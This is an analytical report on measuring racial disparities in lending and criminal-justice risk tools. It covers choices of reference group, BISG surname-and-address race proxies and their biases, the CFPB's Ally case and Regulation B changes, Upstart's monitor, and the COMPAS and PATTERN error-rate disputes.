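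| Black rule | 57% | 49% | 8 points | 13 points |

Both calculations are correct. Under the White rule, the lender would approve 60% of Black applicants instead of 49%, so they lose 11 percentage points by not being treated as White applicants are. Under the Black rule, it would approve 57% of White applicants instead of 70%, so White applicants gain 13 points from their more generous rule. The results differ because the rules are further apart at higher scores, and White applicants have higher scores.

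For an audit of harm to Black applicants, 11 is the more natural answer. It matches the definition Bhutta and colleagues use, which compares how a lender treats Black applicants with how it would treat an otherwise identical group presenting as White. Someone who thinks the lender is too lenient with White applicants might prefer 13. Averaging the two rules gives 12. An ordinary regression with one race coefficient also gives a figure between 11 and 13, because it estimates a single slope between 0.08 and 0.10. That figure will be closer to 11 if most applicants are White.

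The choice can matter more in real data. García and Garriga decomposed the 14.6-point gap between Black and White denial rates in 2024, using income, loan amount, loan type and debt-to-income ratio. If their table follows the usual convention, 10.9 points are unexplained under the White rule and 8.6 under the Black rule. In the text, they report the unexplained part as 58.9% of the gap, or 10.9 points, but 58.9% of 14.6 is 8.6. They apparently used the Black rule for the percentage and the White rule for the points.

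Neither figure is an estimate of discrimination, because the unexplained part includes everything missing from the data. In this case that includes credit scores.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Under the manual, as in employment law, even a justified policy may be illegal if an alternative would serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect. For a lender that uses a statistical model, the alternative may be another model. The lender can look for one by removing or reweighting variables, retraining the model, and comparing how well each version predicts default and how large a disparity it produces.

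The result depends on how the lender measures the disparity. Suppose a search finds two alternatives that predict default as well as the current model.

| Model | White approved | Black approved | Asian approved | Black ratio to White | Black ratio to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60% | 45% | 64% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Alternative A | 56% | 46% | 66% | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Alternative B | 62% | 48% | 62% | 0.77 | 0.77 |

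A lender that uses White applicants as the reference would choose Model A, while one that uses the group with the highest approval rate would choose Model B. Model A improves the Black–White ratio mainly by approving fewer White applicants, while Model B approves more Black applicants. A lender could avoid choosing Model A by also requiring a minimum increase in the focal group's approval rate.

If the lender controls for credit score by comparing only applicants with the same score, its measure leaves out any disparity that the score itself produces. The measure might then show no improvement if the lender replaced the score with an equally accurate predictor that excluded fewer Black applicants. The best ratio among hundreds of candidate models is partly due to luck, so the lender should also check the chosen model on applicants it did not use in the search.

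### Regulation B and the states

A lender now has less reason under federal law to conduct such a search. On 13 November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, published a proposal to remove disparate impact from the regulation. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). It finalised the rule with few changes on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July. By then the CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement of fair lending law, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

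The CFPB holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never authorised disparate impact claims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) defends the agency's rule as a return to the statute's text, after years in which regulators relied on disparities without showing what caused them. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* opposes the rule and objects to two further changes it makes. The rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and it nearly ends for-profit lenders' ability to offer special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The narrower ban matters for approval rates, which leave out anyone who never applies.

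Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Even if they do, lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. The federal change therefore matters most for loans that don't involve housing, such as car loans, credit cards and student loans. Lenders still have to treat similar applicants for these loans alike, so comparisons with a control group remain relevant under the Act even where a low overall approval ratio no longer is.

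Massachusetts had already used its own law against a student lender, Earnest Operations. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement over the company's automated underwriting. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, and that one model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at each applicant's college. She also objected to a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. An auditor who controlled for the college default rate would have compared only applicants from colleges with equal rates, and so would have removed the disparity that the state complained of.

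In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, including California, New York and Illinois, published *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They write that federal agencies cannot rewrite civil rights statutes by rule or memorandum, and that protections against unjustified disparate impact remain enforceable in their states, including for people seeking a loan. The guidance creates no new obligations, but a national lender that stopped computing approval ratios after the CFPB's rule could still have to defend its ratios in these states.

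## Lending audits in which race is estimated

A mortgage lender can compute approval ratios from its own records because its applicants report their race. Most other lenders can't, because Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race. Mortgages covered by the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act are the main exception. A lender may invite applicants to volunteer their race for a compliance check, as Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) note in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, but applicants can decline. An auditor of car loans or credit cards therefore has to estimate who belongs to the focal group and who belongs to the White reference group.

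### Surname and neighbourhood

The usual race proxy in American lending is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with their address. The CFPB, the agency that used it most prominently, explained its version in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014).

The auditor first looks up the surname in a Census Bureau list, which gives the racial make-up of each surname that at least 100 people held in 2000. This gives a starting probability for each of six groups. The auditor then finds the applicant's census area and calculates what share of each group's US population lives there. Bayes' theorem combines the two. For surname $s$, area $g$ and group $r$,

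$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid r')}$$

In *Fair Lending*, Baines and Courchane (2014) work through the case of someone named Johnson who lives in a particular census tract in Washington, DC.

| Group | Share of people named Johnson | Share of the group's US population in the tract | BISG probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 61.6% | 0.0017% | 43.2% |
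| Black | 33.8% | 0.0037% | 51.1% |
| Two or more races | 1.8% | 0.0034% | 2.6% |
| Hispanic | 1.5% | 0.0037% | 2.3% |
| American Indian | 0.9% | 0.0009% | 0.3% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.4% | 0.0026% | 0.5% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives about 0.125 for Black and 0.105 for White, and the six products add up to 0.243. Dividing each product by that total gives the last column, apart from rounding. Most Johnsons are White, but the tract's share of the country's Black population is more than twice its share of the country's White population, so this Johnson is slightly more likely to be Black than White.

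The formula assumes that, within each race, surname and address are unrelated. In the CFPB's example, it would be less accurate if Black people named Jones favoured a certain neighbourhood more than other Black people and other Joneses did. The surname list leaves out about 10% of the population. The CFPB dropped those applicants, while other analysts give them the national racial mix as a starting point. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) trains a language-based model on the listed surnames and uses it to predict the racial make-up of unlisted ones.

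The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications from people who had reported their race. Given a randomly chosen Black applicant and a randomly chosen non-Black applicant, BISG assigns the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black 95% of the time. The method did similarly well for White, Hispanic and Asian applicants. For American Indian and multiracial applicants, the probabilities had almost no correlation with reported race, so auditors who rely on BISG can learn very little about either group.

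### Cut-offs and weights

An auditor can assign applicants to a group if their estimated probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, such as 50% or 80%, and drop those who don't exceed it for any group, or can keep everyone and weight them by probability. The Johnson in Washington counts as Black with a 50% cut-off and is dropped with an 80% one. With weighting, the same Johnson counts as 0.51 of a Black applicant and 0.43 of a White one, so the decision on this loan affects both the focal group's rate and the reference group's.

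Each method can misstate a disparity even when the probabilities are exactly right. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two neighbourhoods, and the auditor knows the racial make-up of each neighbourhood but not the race of any applicant.

| Neighbourhood | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | 63 of 70 (90%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 87 of 100 |
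| Poorer | 21 of 30 (70%) | 42 of 70 (60%) | 63 of 100 |
| Both | 84 of 100 | 66 of 100 | 150 of 200 |

The true gap is 18 percentage points and the impact ratio is 0.79. An auditor with a 50% cut-off labels everyone in the richer neighbourhood White and everyone in the poorer one Black. This gives rates of 87% and 63%, with a gap of 24 points and a ratio of 0.72. An auditor who weights by probability calculates a White rate of 0.7 × 87% + 0.3 × 63%, or 79.8%, and a Black rate of 70.2%. The gap is 9.6 points and the ratio is 0.88, which is above four-fifths. An auditor with an 80% cut-off can't classify anybody.

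Chen and colleagues worked out where these errors come from. A cut-off mislabels Black people who live among White people, and White people who live among Black people. Two things then matter:

- If applicants of the same race do better in mostly White neighbourhoods, the cut-off tends to overstate the gap. The Black applicants it labels correctly are the ones in neighbourhoods with low approval rates.
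- If White applicants do better than their Black neighbours, the cut-off tends to understate the gap, because each labelled group contains people from the other.

In the example, moving to the richer neighbourhood raises an applicant's chance of approval by 20 points and being White raises it by 10, so the first effect outweighs the second. If both differences were 20 points, the errors would cancel and the cut-off would give the right answer by accident. Chen and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a lender approves everyone in a neighbourhood that is 70% White and nobody in one that is 70% Black. The true gap is 40 points, but using the cut-off gives an estimate of 100.

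The error from weighting is simpler. If $A$ is race, $Y$ is the decision and $Z$ is the information behind the probabilities, the estimated rate for group $u$ differs from the true one, in a large sample, by

$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbb{1}\{A=u\},\, Y \mid Z)]}{P(A=u)}$$

The numerator measures how strongly group membership is associated with approval among people with the same proxy value. In the example it is 0.021 for White applicants. Dividing by their share of the pool, one half, shows that weighting understates their approval rate by 4.2 points, and it overstates the Black rate by the same amount. Weighting is exact only if the lender approves neighbours at the same rate whatever their race. It understates the gap if White applicants are approved more often than their Black neighbours, which is the disparity a fair lending audit is meant to detect.

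Chen and colleagues found both errors when they examined about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using only the census tract to estimate race. Cut-offs overstated the Black–White and Hispanic–White gaps, and weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and raised the share of unclassified applicants from 6.5% to 63%. For Asian applicants, the cut-off overstated or understated the gap depending on its level. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against treating a lower cut-off as a general remedy.

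### How much can the data establish?

An auditor can also ask which gaps are possible given what is known. Kallus, Mao and Zhou take this approach in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019). Within each set of people who share the same proxy information, the share who are both in group $a$ and approved must satisfy

$$\max\{0,\ P(Y{=}1 \mid z) + P(A{=}a \mid z) - 1\} \ \le\ P(Y{=}1, A{=}a \mid z)\ \le\ \min\{P(Y{=}1 \mid z),\ P(A{=}a \mid z)\}$$

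In the richer neighbourhood, the lender approved 87 people and 70 applicants were White, so between 57 and 70 of the approved applicants were White. In the poorer neighbourhood, between 0 and 30 were. In total, the lender approved between 57 and 100 of the 100 White applicants, and the rest of its 150 approvals went to Black applicants. The gap in approval rates could be anything from 50 points in favour of White applicants to 36 points in favour of Black applicants.

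With limits this wide, an auditor can't tell which group the lender favoured. The limits narrow when the proxy separates the groups well. If the neighbourhoods were 95% White and 95% Black, with the same overall approval rates, the gap would have to be between 14 and 34 points against Black applicants. Kallus, Mao and Zhou derive similar limits for differences in error rates. Any single figure inside the limits depends on an assumption that the lender's data cannot confirm.

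### Newer estimates

Much of the later work looks for a more believable assumption. McCartan and colleagues, in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2024), assume that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people who share the same race and other proxy information. Suppose that in the richer neighbourhood 90% of the applicants with one surname are White, and 50% of those with another. The lender approves 89% of the first group and 85% of the second. Approval rates differ by 4 points and the White share differs by 40 points, which implies that White applicants have a 10-point advantage over their Black neighbours. This is the correct figure. In a test on North Carolina voter records, the method reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%.

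Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, reach a similar result with an ordinary regression of approvals on the race probabilities. Like weighting, the regression uses the probabilities directly, but it estimates how approval changes as the probability of being White rises, then extends the line to 0% and 100%.

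The regression gives badly wrong estimates if the neighbourhood itself affects approval. In the two-neighbourhood example, approval rises by 24 points as the White share rises by 40. Extending the line gives an impossible White approval rate of 105%, a Black rate of 45% and a gap of 60 points. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose leaving address out and using surname alone, which makes the estimate less precise. They also adjust the starting probabilities for income. On partly simulated data based on Los Angeles mortgages from 2023, the typical error in the Black–White impact ratio was 2.2 percentage points with both changes, compared with 10.6 for weighting with standard probabilities. The improvement can't all be attributed to the regression, because the probabilities changed too. It also depends on the assumption that surname doesn't predict approval within a racial group. If Black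 applicants with distinctively Black surnames have lower incomes than Black applicants named Smith, that assumption fails and the estimate is biased again.

This work has undermined the case for weighting. Fisher and colleagues cite figures from Lendio, an online marketplace for small business loans, where weighting gave a racial gap in approvals of 1.4 points with BISG probabilities and 2.3 points with probabilities estimated from images. But the newer research doesn't support cut-offs either. According to the revised version of *STRATA* (2025), *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that when analysts put assigned race into a regression, each group's coefficient mixes the true effects of several groups. The estimated disparity can then shrink even if most of the labels are correct. For example, if 20% of the people labelled Black are White, 5% of those labelled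 White are Black, and the mistakes are unrelated to approval, a true gap of 18 points becomes 13.5.

Chen and colleagues found that cut-offs overstated gaps in mortgage data because the mistakes there were related to approval. Both results can be right, and an auditor without any true race data can't easily tell which applies. According to *ℓBISG* (2026), BISG remains the standard proxy, but few countries other than the United States have the name and address statistics it requires.

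### The auto-lending cases

These technical questions became a political dispute when the CFPB used BISG against car lenders. A car dealer often arranges a buyer's loan and sells the contract to a finance company. The finance company quotes the dealer an interest rate, and the dealer may charge the buyer a higher one and be paid for the markup. The dealer can see the buyer, but the contract doesn't record the buyer's race.

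In December 2013 Ally, one of the largest car lenders, agreed to pay $98 million, including $80 million for borrowers, to settle claims by the CFPB and the Justice Department. The agencies alleged that Ally's markup policy had harmed about 235,000 Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. They used the average markup for borrowers they estimated to be non-Hispanic White as the reference. They alleged that Black borrowers' markups were 0.29 percentage points higher on average, which cost them an average of over $300 each during the life of the loan.

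Baines and Courchane, of the consultancy Charles River Associates, replied to this campaign with a study commissioned by the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group. They applied BISG to about 292,000 mortgage applications with reported race and compared their results with the CFPB's.

| Result for Black mortgage applicants | CFPB | Baines and Courchane |
|---|---|---|
| Reported share of applicants | 6.2% | 7.8% |
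| Share according to BISG probabilities | 7.5% | 11.0% |
| Overstatement of their number | 20% | 41% |
| Share correctly identified with an 80% cut-off | 39% | 24% |

Baines and Courchane also regressed mortgage interest rates on race without controls. With reported race, Black borrowers paid 0.14 percentage points more than White borrowers. With BISG probabilities, the gap was 0.26 points, an overstatement of 87%. The gap for Hispanic borrowers rose from 0.19 to 0.30 points. They argued that the CFPB was exaggerating both the number of victims and the harm to each.

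The regression result is what we would expect if borrowers in mostly Black neighbourhoods paid higher rates regardless of their own race, perhaps because of lower credit scores. The same error turned an 18-point gap into a 60-point one. The result is good evidence against regressing on BISG probabilities without controls, but the error may be a different size for dealer markups. As a remedy, Baines and Courchane proposed leaving anyone with a probability below 50% out of the calculation of harm, but in their data a 50% cut-off missed 52% of Black applicants, and 44% of the people it labelled Black were not Black.

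The CFPB acknowledged that BISG overstated the number of minority mortgage applicants. It attributed this to mortgage applicants being whiter than the general population. It expected a smaller error for car loans, and Baines and Courchane's survey figures partly support that. In 2012 Black households were 13.0% of all households and made 6.0% of financed purchases of new vehicles, but 14.4% of financed purchases of used ones. Weighting these shares by the numbers of new and used vehicles sold with financing in 2013 gives about 11% of all financed purchases. Black people were therefore less under-represented among car borrowers than among mortgage applicants, where their share was about half their share of adults.

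American Banker's *CFPB Overestimates Potential Discrimination, Documents Show* describes internal CFPB documents, including a 2013 memo about a bank other than Ally. In the memo, the head of the CFPB's fair lending office accepted "some risk of overestimating disparities" because the alternative carried an equal or greater risk of missing harm. The documents also suggest that the choice of controls affected the estimated harm more than the proxy did. CFPB staff first estimated direct harm at Ally at $41 million without controls, and calculated that controls of the kind Ally wanted would reduce the estimate to $5.3 million, a factor of nearly eight. The two proxy errors that Baines and Courchane reported for Black borrowers would inflate the estimate by a factor of about 2.6 if both applied in full. The CFPB rejected Ally's controls for creditworthiness, saying they reflected neither the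 markup policy nor a legitimate business need.

After the settlement, the CFPB had to decide whom to pay, but BISG can estimate how many borrowers in a large group are Black without identifying which ones. A better estimate of the average gap would not have solved this problem. *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy, Part II* (2016), a hostile account by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee that quotes internal presentations, describes the options. Under a proportional rule, someone with a 40% probability of being in a minority group who had paid $200 more than the average White borrower would receive $80. Under a cut-off rule, everyone above a set probability would receive full damages. Staff calculated that the cut-off would have to be as low as 30% to 40% for the number of recipients to match the estimated number of victims, and expected some White borrowers to receive money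 under either rule.

The Republican staff also objected to the CFPB's definition of an overcharged borrower as a minority borrower who paid more than the average White markup. Many White borrowers paid more than that average too. The average can be used to measure a group's disparity, but paying more than the average doesn't show that a particular borrower was treated unfairly.

Congress overturned the CFPB's guidance on car lending in 2018, and the agency's 2026 changes to Regulation B removed the disparate impact theory that cases like Ally's depended on. Researchers have continued to look for disparities. A newer study by Lanning used BISG and found racial and ethnic disparities. The American Financial Services Association criticised the study in *Disparities in Indirect Auto Loans* (2023) and repeated its consultants' objections to the proxy.

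### Upstart's monitor

The audits of Upstart, an online lender, resulted from an agreement rather than enforcement. Upstart's machine-learning model uses unconventional data, including information about borrowers' higher education. Two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, were concerned that the education data could disadvantage communities of colour. Upstart and the two groups appointed the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, and it published four reports, starting with the *Initial Report of the Independent Monitor* (2021).

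The monitor, Relman Colfax, compared Black applicants with non-Hispanic White applicants without controlling for creditworthiness. In its second report, it found approval disparities that were both statistically and practically significant. Under its method, such disparities triggered a search for a less discriminatory model that would predict equally well, but did not prove a violation.

The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) reported that the monitor's first results on price showed no significant disparities for any protected group. A note in the final report records some differences in annual percentage rates, including for Black borrowers, so the monitor probably meant that no disparity was large enough to meet its test. The monitor also found no quantitative evidence that any variable in the model was a close substitute for race or another protected attribute. However, a model without such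 a variable can still produce a large disparity if many of its variables are each weakly related to race.

By its third report, in September 2022, the monitor had found a model that it thought would probably have been a workable alternative with smaller disparities for Black applicants. But Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, Relman Colfax explains, so the monitor recommended applying the same search to the new version instead of adopting the alternative. The same problem can arise in any audit of a model that its developer keeps changing.

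The monitorship ended in March 2024. According to *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's recommendations. The impasse probably concerned when a lender should adopt a less discriminatory alternative, and how much loss of predictive accuracy would make one unworkable. Relman Colfax (2024) still believed that a viable alternative had existed.

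According to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart described the disparities as an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequity, including in credit scores, and called its model one of the fairest on the market. The company compared its model with other lenders', whereas the monitor compared Black and White applicants assessed by Upstart's model. Upstart could have approved more Black applicants than a traditional lender would and still have had a large Black–White gap.

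## Risk scores in criminal justice

Jails and prisons record race, so an auditor of a criminal risk score can usually form a focal group and a reference group without a proxy. But the auditor also has to choose which members of each group to compare. One option is to compare the people who did not reoffend, using the false positive rate, which is the share of them the tool flagged. The other is to compare the people the tool flagged by the share who reoffended, called precision or positive predictive value.

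With White defendants as the reference group, an audit of COMPAS can find that either Black or White defendants fared worse, depending on whether it divides wrongful flags by the number of defendants who did not reoffend or by the number flagged. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants and 349 White defendants. They made up 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the White defendants who did not reoffend, so Black defendants fared much worse by the first measure. They also made up 37% of the Black defendants and 41% of the White defendants COMPAS flagged, so White defendants fared slightly worse by the second.

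### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

Northpointe, now called equivant, sells COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) and keeps the formula secret. COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, using about two dozen items such as age, criminal history and employment. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Judges in Broward County used the scores to help decide whom to release before trial.

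ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. Its reporters matched these people to later criminal records by name and date of birth, and found wrong matches in 3.75% of a sample of 400. They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They calculated error rates using 7,214 defendants with two years of records, and treated a medium or high score as a flag.

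| | Black | White | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 | 552 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 | 128 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 | 223 |
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 | 161 |
| Share who reoffended | 51.4% | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 18.8% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 58.1% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% | 55.7% |

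ProPublica published counts for Black defendants, White defendants and all defendants, and subtraction gives the counts for those who were neither Black nor White. This third group had the lowest false positive rate. The rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for White defendants and 2.4 times the rate for the third group. The cut-off affects the ratio more than the choice of reference group does. When the reporters flagged only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for White defendants, a ratio of about three.

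The reporters also ran a regression that controlled for age, sex, earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending. They found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than White defendants to get a medium or high score. As in the mortgage regressions, the omitted categories set the baseline, which here was a White man aged 25 to 45, facing a felony charge, with no earlier offences and no later arrest.

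The 45% applies only to that man. The regression estimates a constant ratio of odds, 1.61, and the same ratio of odds produces different ratios of probability for different people. The published coefficients give these chances of a medium or high score for men who face a felony charge and do not reoffend:

| Reference person | If White | If Black | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25–45, no earlier offences | 17.9% | 25.9% | 1.45 |
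| Under 25, no earlier offences | 44.6% | 56.4% | 1.27 |
| Under 25, five earlier offences | 75.5% | 83.3% | 1.10 |

Changing the reference person's ethnicity has a larger effect. A Hispanic man otherwise like the first reference person has a 12.4% chance of a medium or high score, and the Black man's chance is 2.1 times that. The regression sorts age into three bands. If Black defendants are younger than White defendants within a band, some of the effect of age will show up as an effect of race.

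### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered that COMPAS predicts equally well for both races, citing its precision. The company dismissed ProPublica's error counts as being of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency", a phrase that ProPublica quoted when it stood by its findings. An official looking at a high score doesn't yet know whether the defendant will reoffend, and can use precision to judge how far to trust the score. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

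In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended COMPAS on similar grounds. They kept only the Black and White defendants and compared people with the same risk label.

| COMPAS label | White defendants who reoffended | Black defendants who reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

A risk label meant nearly the same thing for both groups, though Black defendants reoffended slightly more often than White defendants with the same label. Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had developed these scales for people on probation or parole, while ProPublica tested them on people awaiting trial. That is a fair criticism of how Broward County used the tool, but ProPublica was right to audit the tool as the county used it. Their objection to merging medium and high scores is weaker, because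 the ratio between Black and White defendants grew when ProPublica separated the scores. Their criticism of one regression is stronger, because the reporters treated a p-value of 0.0578 as evidence of a difference in a sample of over 10,000.

### The error-rate identity

Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that the two sides' measures are linked by arithmetic. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ reoffend, and the tool flags $(1-\text{FNR})\,pN$ of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones, where PPV is the precision. Dividing the wrong flags by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

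$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

Suppose a tool has a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in two groups of 1,000 people with different base rates.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 160 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 26.7% |

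To lower the first group's false positive rate to 26.7%, the tool could wrongly flag only 133 people in that group. If its precision stays at 60%, it can then correctly flag only 200 people, and it misses 60% of the group's reoffenders instead of 40%. If it still correctly flags 300, its precision for the group must rise to 69%. An imperfect tool can have the same false positive rate, precision and miss rate across groups only when their base rates are equal.

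The Black false positive rate under COMPAS was 1.91 times the White rate. The identity splits this ratio into three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 0.85 from the higher precision for Black defendants, and 1.38 from the larger share of Black reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged. Base rates alone therefore did not force a gap of this size. If COMPAS had flagged equal shares of Black and White reoffenders, with each group's precision unchanged, the ratio would have been 1.39. But a tool that gives one group higher scores on average and applies one cut-off to everybody will usually flag a larger share of that group's reoffenders.

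Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, and so denies that there are two worthwhile goals to trade off. One reason to doubt the measure is that a group's false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. If police had arrested another 1,000 White people who all scored low and did not reoffend, the White false positive rate would have dropped from 23.5% to 14.0%. The Black rate would have risen from 1.9 to 3.2 times the White rate, even though every defendant in the original data would have had the same COMPAS score.

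Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a data-processing mistake that left too many reoffenders in the two-year files, which inflates base rates and precision. The mistake should have much less effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because the first covers only people who did not reoffend and the second only people who did.

### Hispanic defendants and women

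Both sides compared Black defendants with White ones. Hamilton (2019), in *The Biased Algorithm*, used the same data to compare Hispanic defendants with all non-Hispanic defendants. Among people with a high score for general reoffending, 57% of Hispanic defendants and 75% of the others reoffended. For medium scores on the violent crime scale, the figures were 8% and 27%. Hispanic defendants with medium violence scores reoffended less often than those with low scores.

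The 57% precision for Hispanic defendants is well below the 73% to 75% that Flores and colleagues found for White and Black defendants, so the gap doesn't depend on which group Hamilton used as the reference. The 57% is uncertain, however, because the published rates imply that only about 46 Hispanic defendants had high scores for general reoffending. Its 95% interval is roughly 43% to 71%.

Other results are more sensitive to the reference group, because more than half of the non-Hispanic defendants were Black. Hamilton reports that Hispanic defendants were 20% less likely to reoffend than non-Hispanic defendants, or about 37% against 46%. The White rate was 39%, so Hispanic defendants were only about 5% less likely to reoffend than White defendants. Similarly, COMPAS flagged a much smaller share of Hispanic than of non-Hispanic reoffenders, but it also flagged a far smaller share of White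 reoffenders (52%) than of Black ones (72%).

COMPAS caught a smaller share of Hispanic reoffenders and was less precise for Hispanic defendants, so Hamilton argues that nobody has to choose between ProPublica's measures and Northpointe's in their case. But ProPublica's main complaint was about false positives, and Hispanic defendants probably had fewer of those than White defendants, because the false positive rate for defendants who were neither Black nor White, most of them Hispanic, was lower than the White rate. Northpointe's measure therefore suggests that a high score was unfair to Hispanic defendants, while ProPublica's suggests that they were the least likely to get one by mistake. For Black defendants, it was ProPublica's measure that suggested unfairness and Northpointe's that did not.

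Women also reoffended less than their scores implied. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. This 13.7-point gap is several times the Black–White gap in precision. Women were 19% more likely than otherwise similar men to get a medium or high score for general reoffending, but less likely to get one for violent reoffending. Northpointe sold a version of the test designed for women, but Broward County did not use it.

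### PATTERN, the federal prison tool

The US Bureau of Prisons scores federal prisoners with PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. Eligible prisoners earn up to 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes. Those with minimum or low scores can earn five more, so a medium or high score can delay release.

The First Step Act of 2018 requires PATTERN, the risk assessment tool created under it, to be revalidated every year. As of January 2026, the latest revalidation on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page was the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). It covers 35,136 men and 5,157 women who left prison between October 2018 and September 2019. PATTERN was not yet in use, so the researchers calculated the scores from old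 records. The study defines general reoffending as a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years.

PATTERN has separate scoring rules for men and women, and the researchers compared each racial group with White people of the same sex. The table shows the results for men on the general scale. For the last column, the researchers used a regression to compare men with equal scores.

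| Men | Reoffended | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision | Reoffending compared with White men with equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.2% | 19% | 37% | 72% | – |
| Black | 50.0% | 41% | 23% | 66% | 6.6 points lower |
| Hispanic | 42.3% | 23% | 39% | 66% | 4.3 points lower |
| Native American | 72.4% | 41% | 25% | 83% | 12.5 points higher |
| Asian | 27.7% | 12% | 37% | 67% | 9.3 points lower |

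PATTERN has the same false positive rate for Black and Native American men, more than twice its rate for White men. But among men with the same score, Black men reoffended less often than White men, and Native American men reoffended more often. Relative to White men, PATTERN therefore overstated the risk for Black men and understated it for Native American men. Comparing false positive rates alone does not reveal this difference.

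The defence that worked for COMPAS does not work for PATTERN, because PATTERN's lower precision for Black people widens the gap in false positives, whereas COMPAS's higher precision for Black defendants reduced it.

| Factor in the Black–White ratio of false positive rates | COMPAS | PATTERN, men |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | 1.63 | 1.32 |
| Precision | 0.85 | 1.32 |
| Share of reoffenders flagged | 1.38 | 1.23 |
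| Ratio of false positive rates | 1.91 | 2.14 |

The results for women are even harder to explain by base rates. Black women reoffended less often than White women (26.6% against 34.2%), but their false positive rate was slightly higher (13% against 11%). Among women with equal scores, the reoffending rate was 7.9 percentage points lower for Black women than for White women, a wider gap than the 6.9 points in the previous year's group. The equivalent gap for Black men had also widened.

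A PATTERN score is a number of points, not a probability, so "overprediction" in this validation is always relative to White people. If Native American men were the reference group, PATTERN would overpredict for White men by about 12.5 points and for every other group by more. The method shows only that the same score corresponds to different recidivism rates in different groups, although the researchers' wording suggests that White people's scores are the accurate ones.

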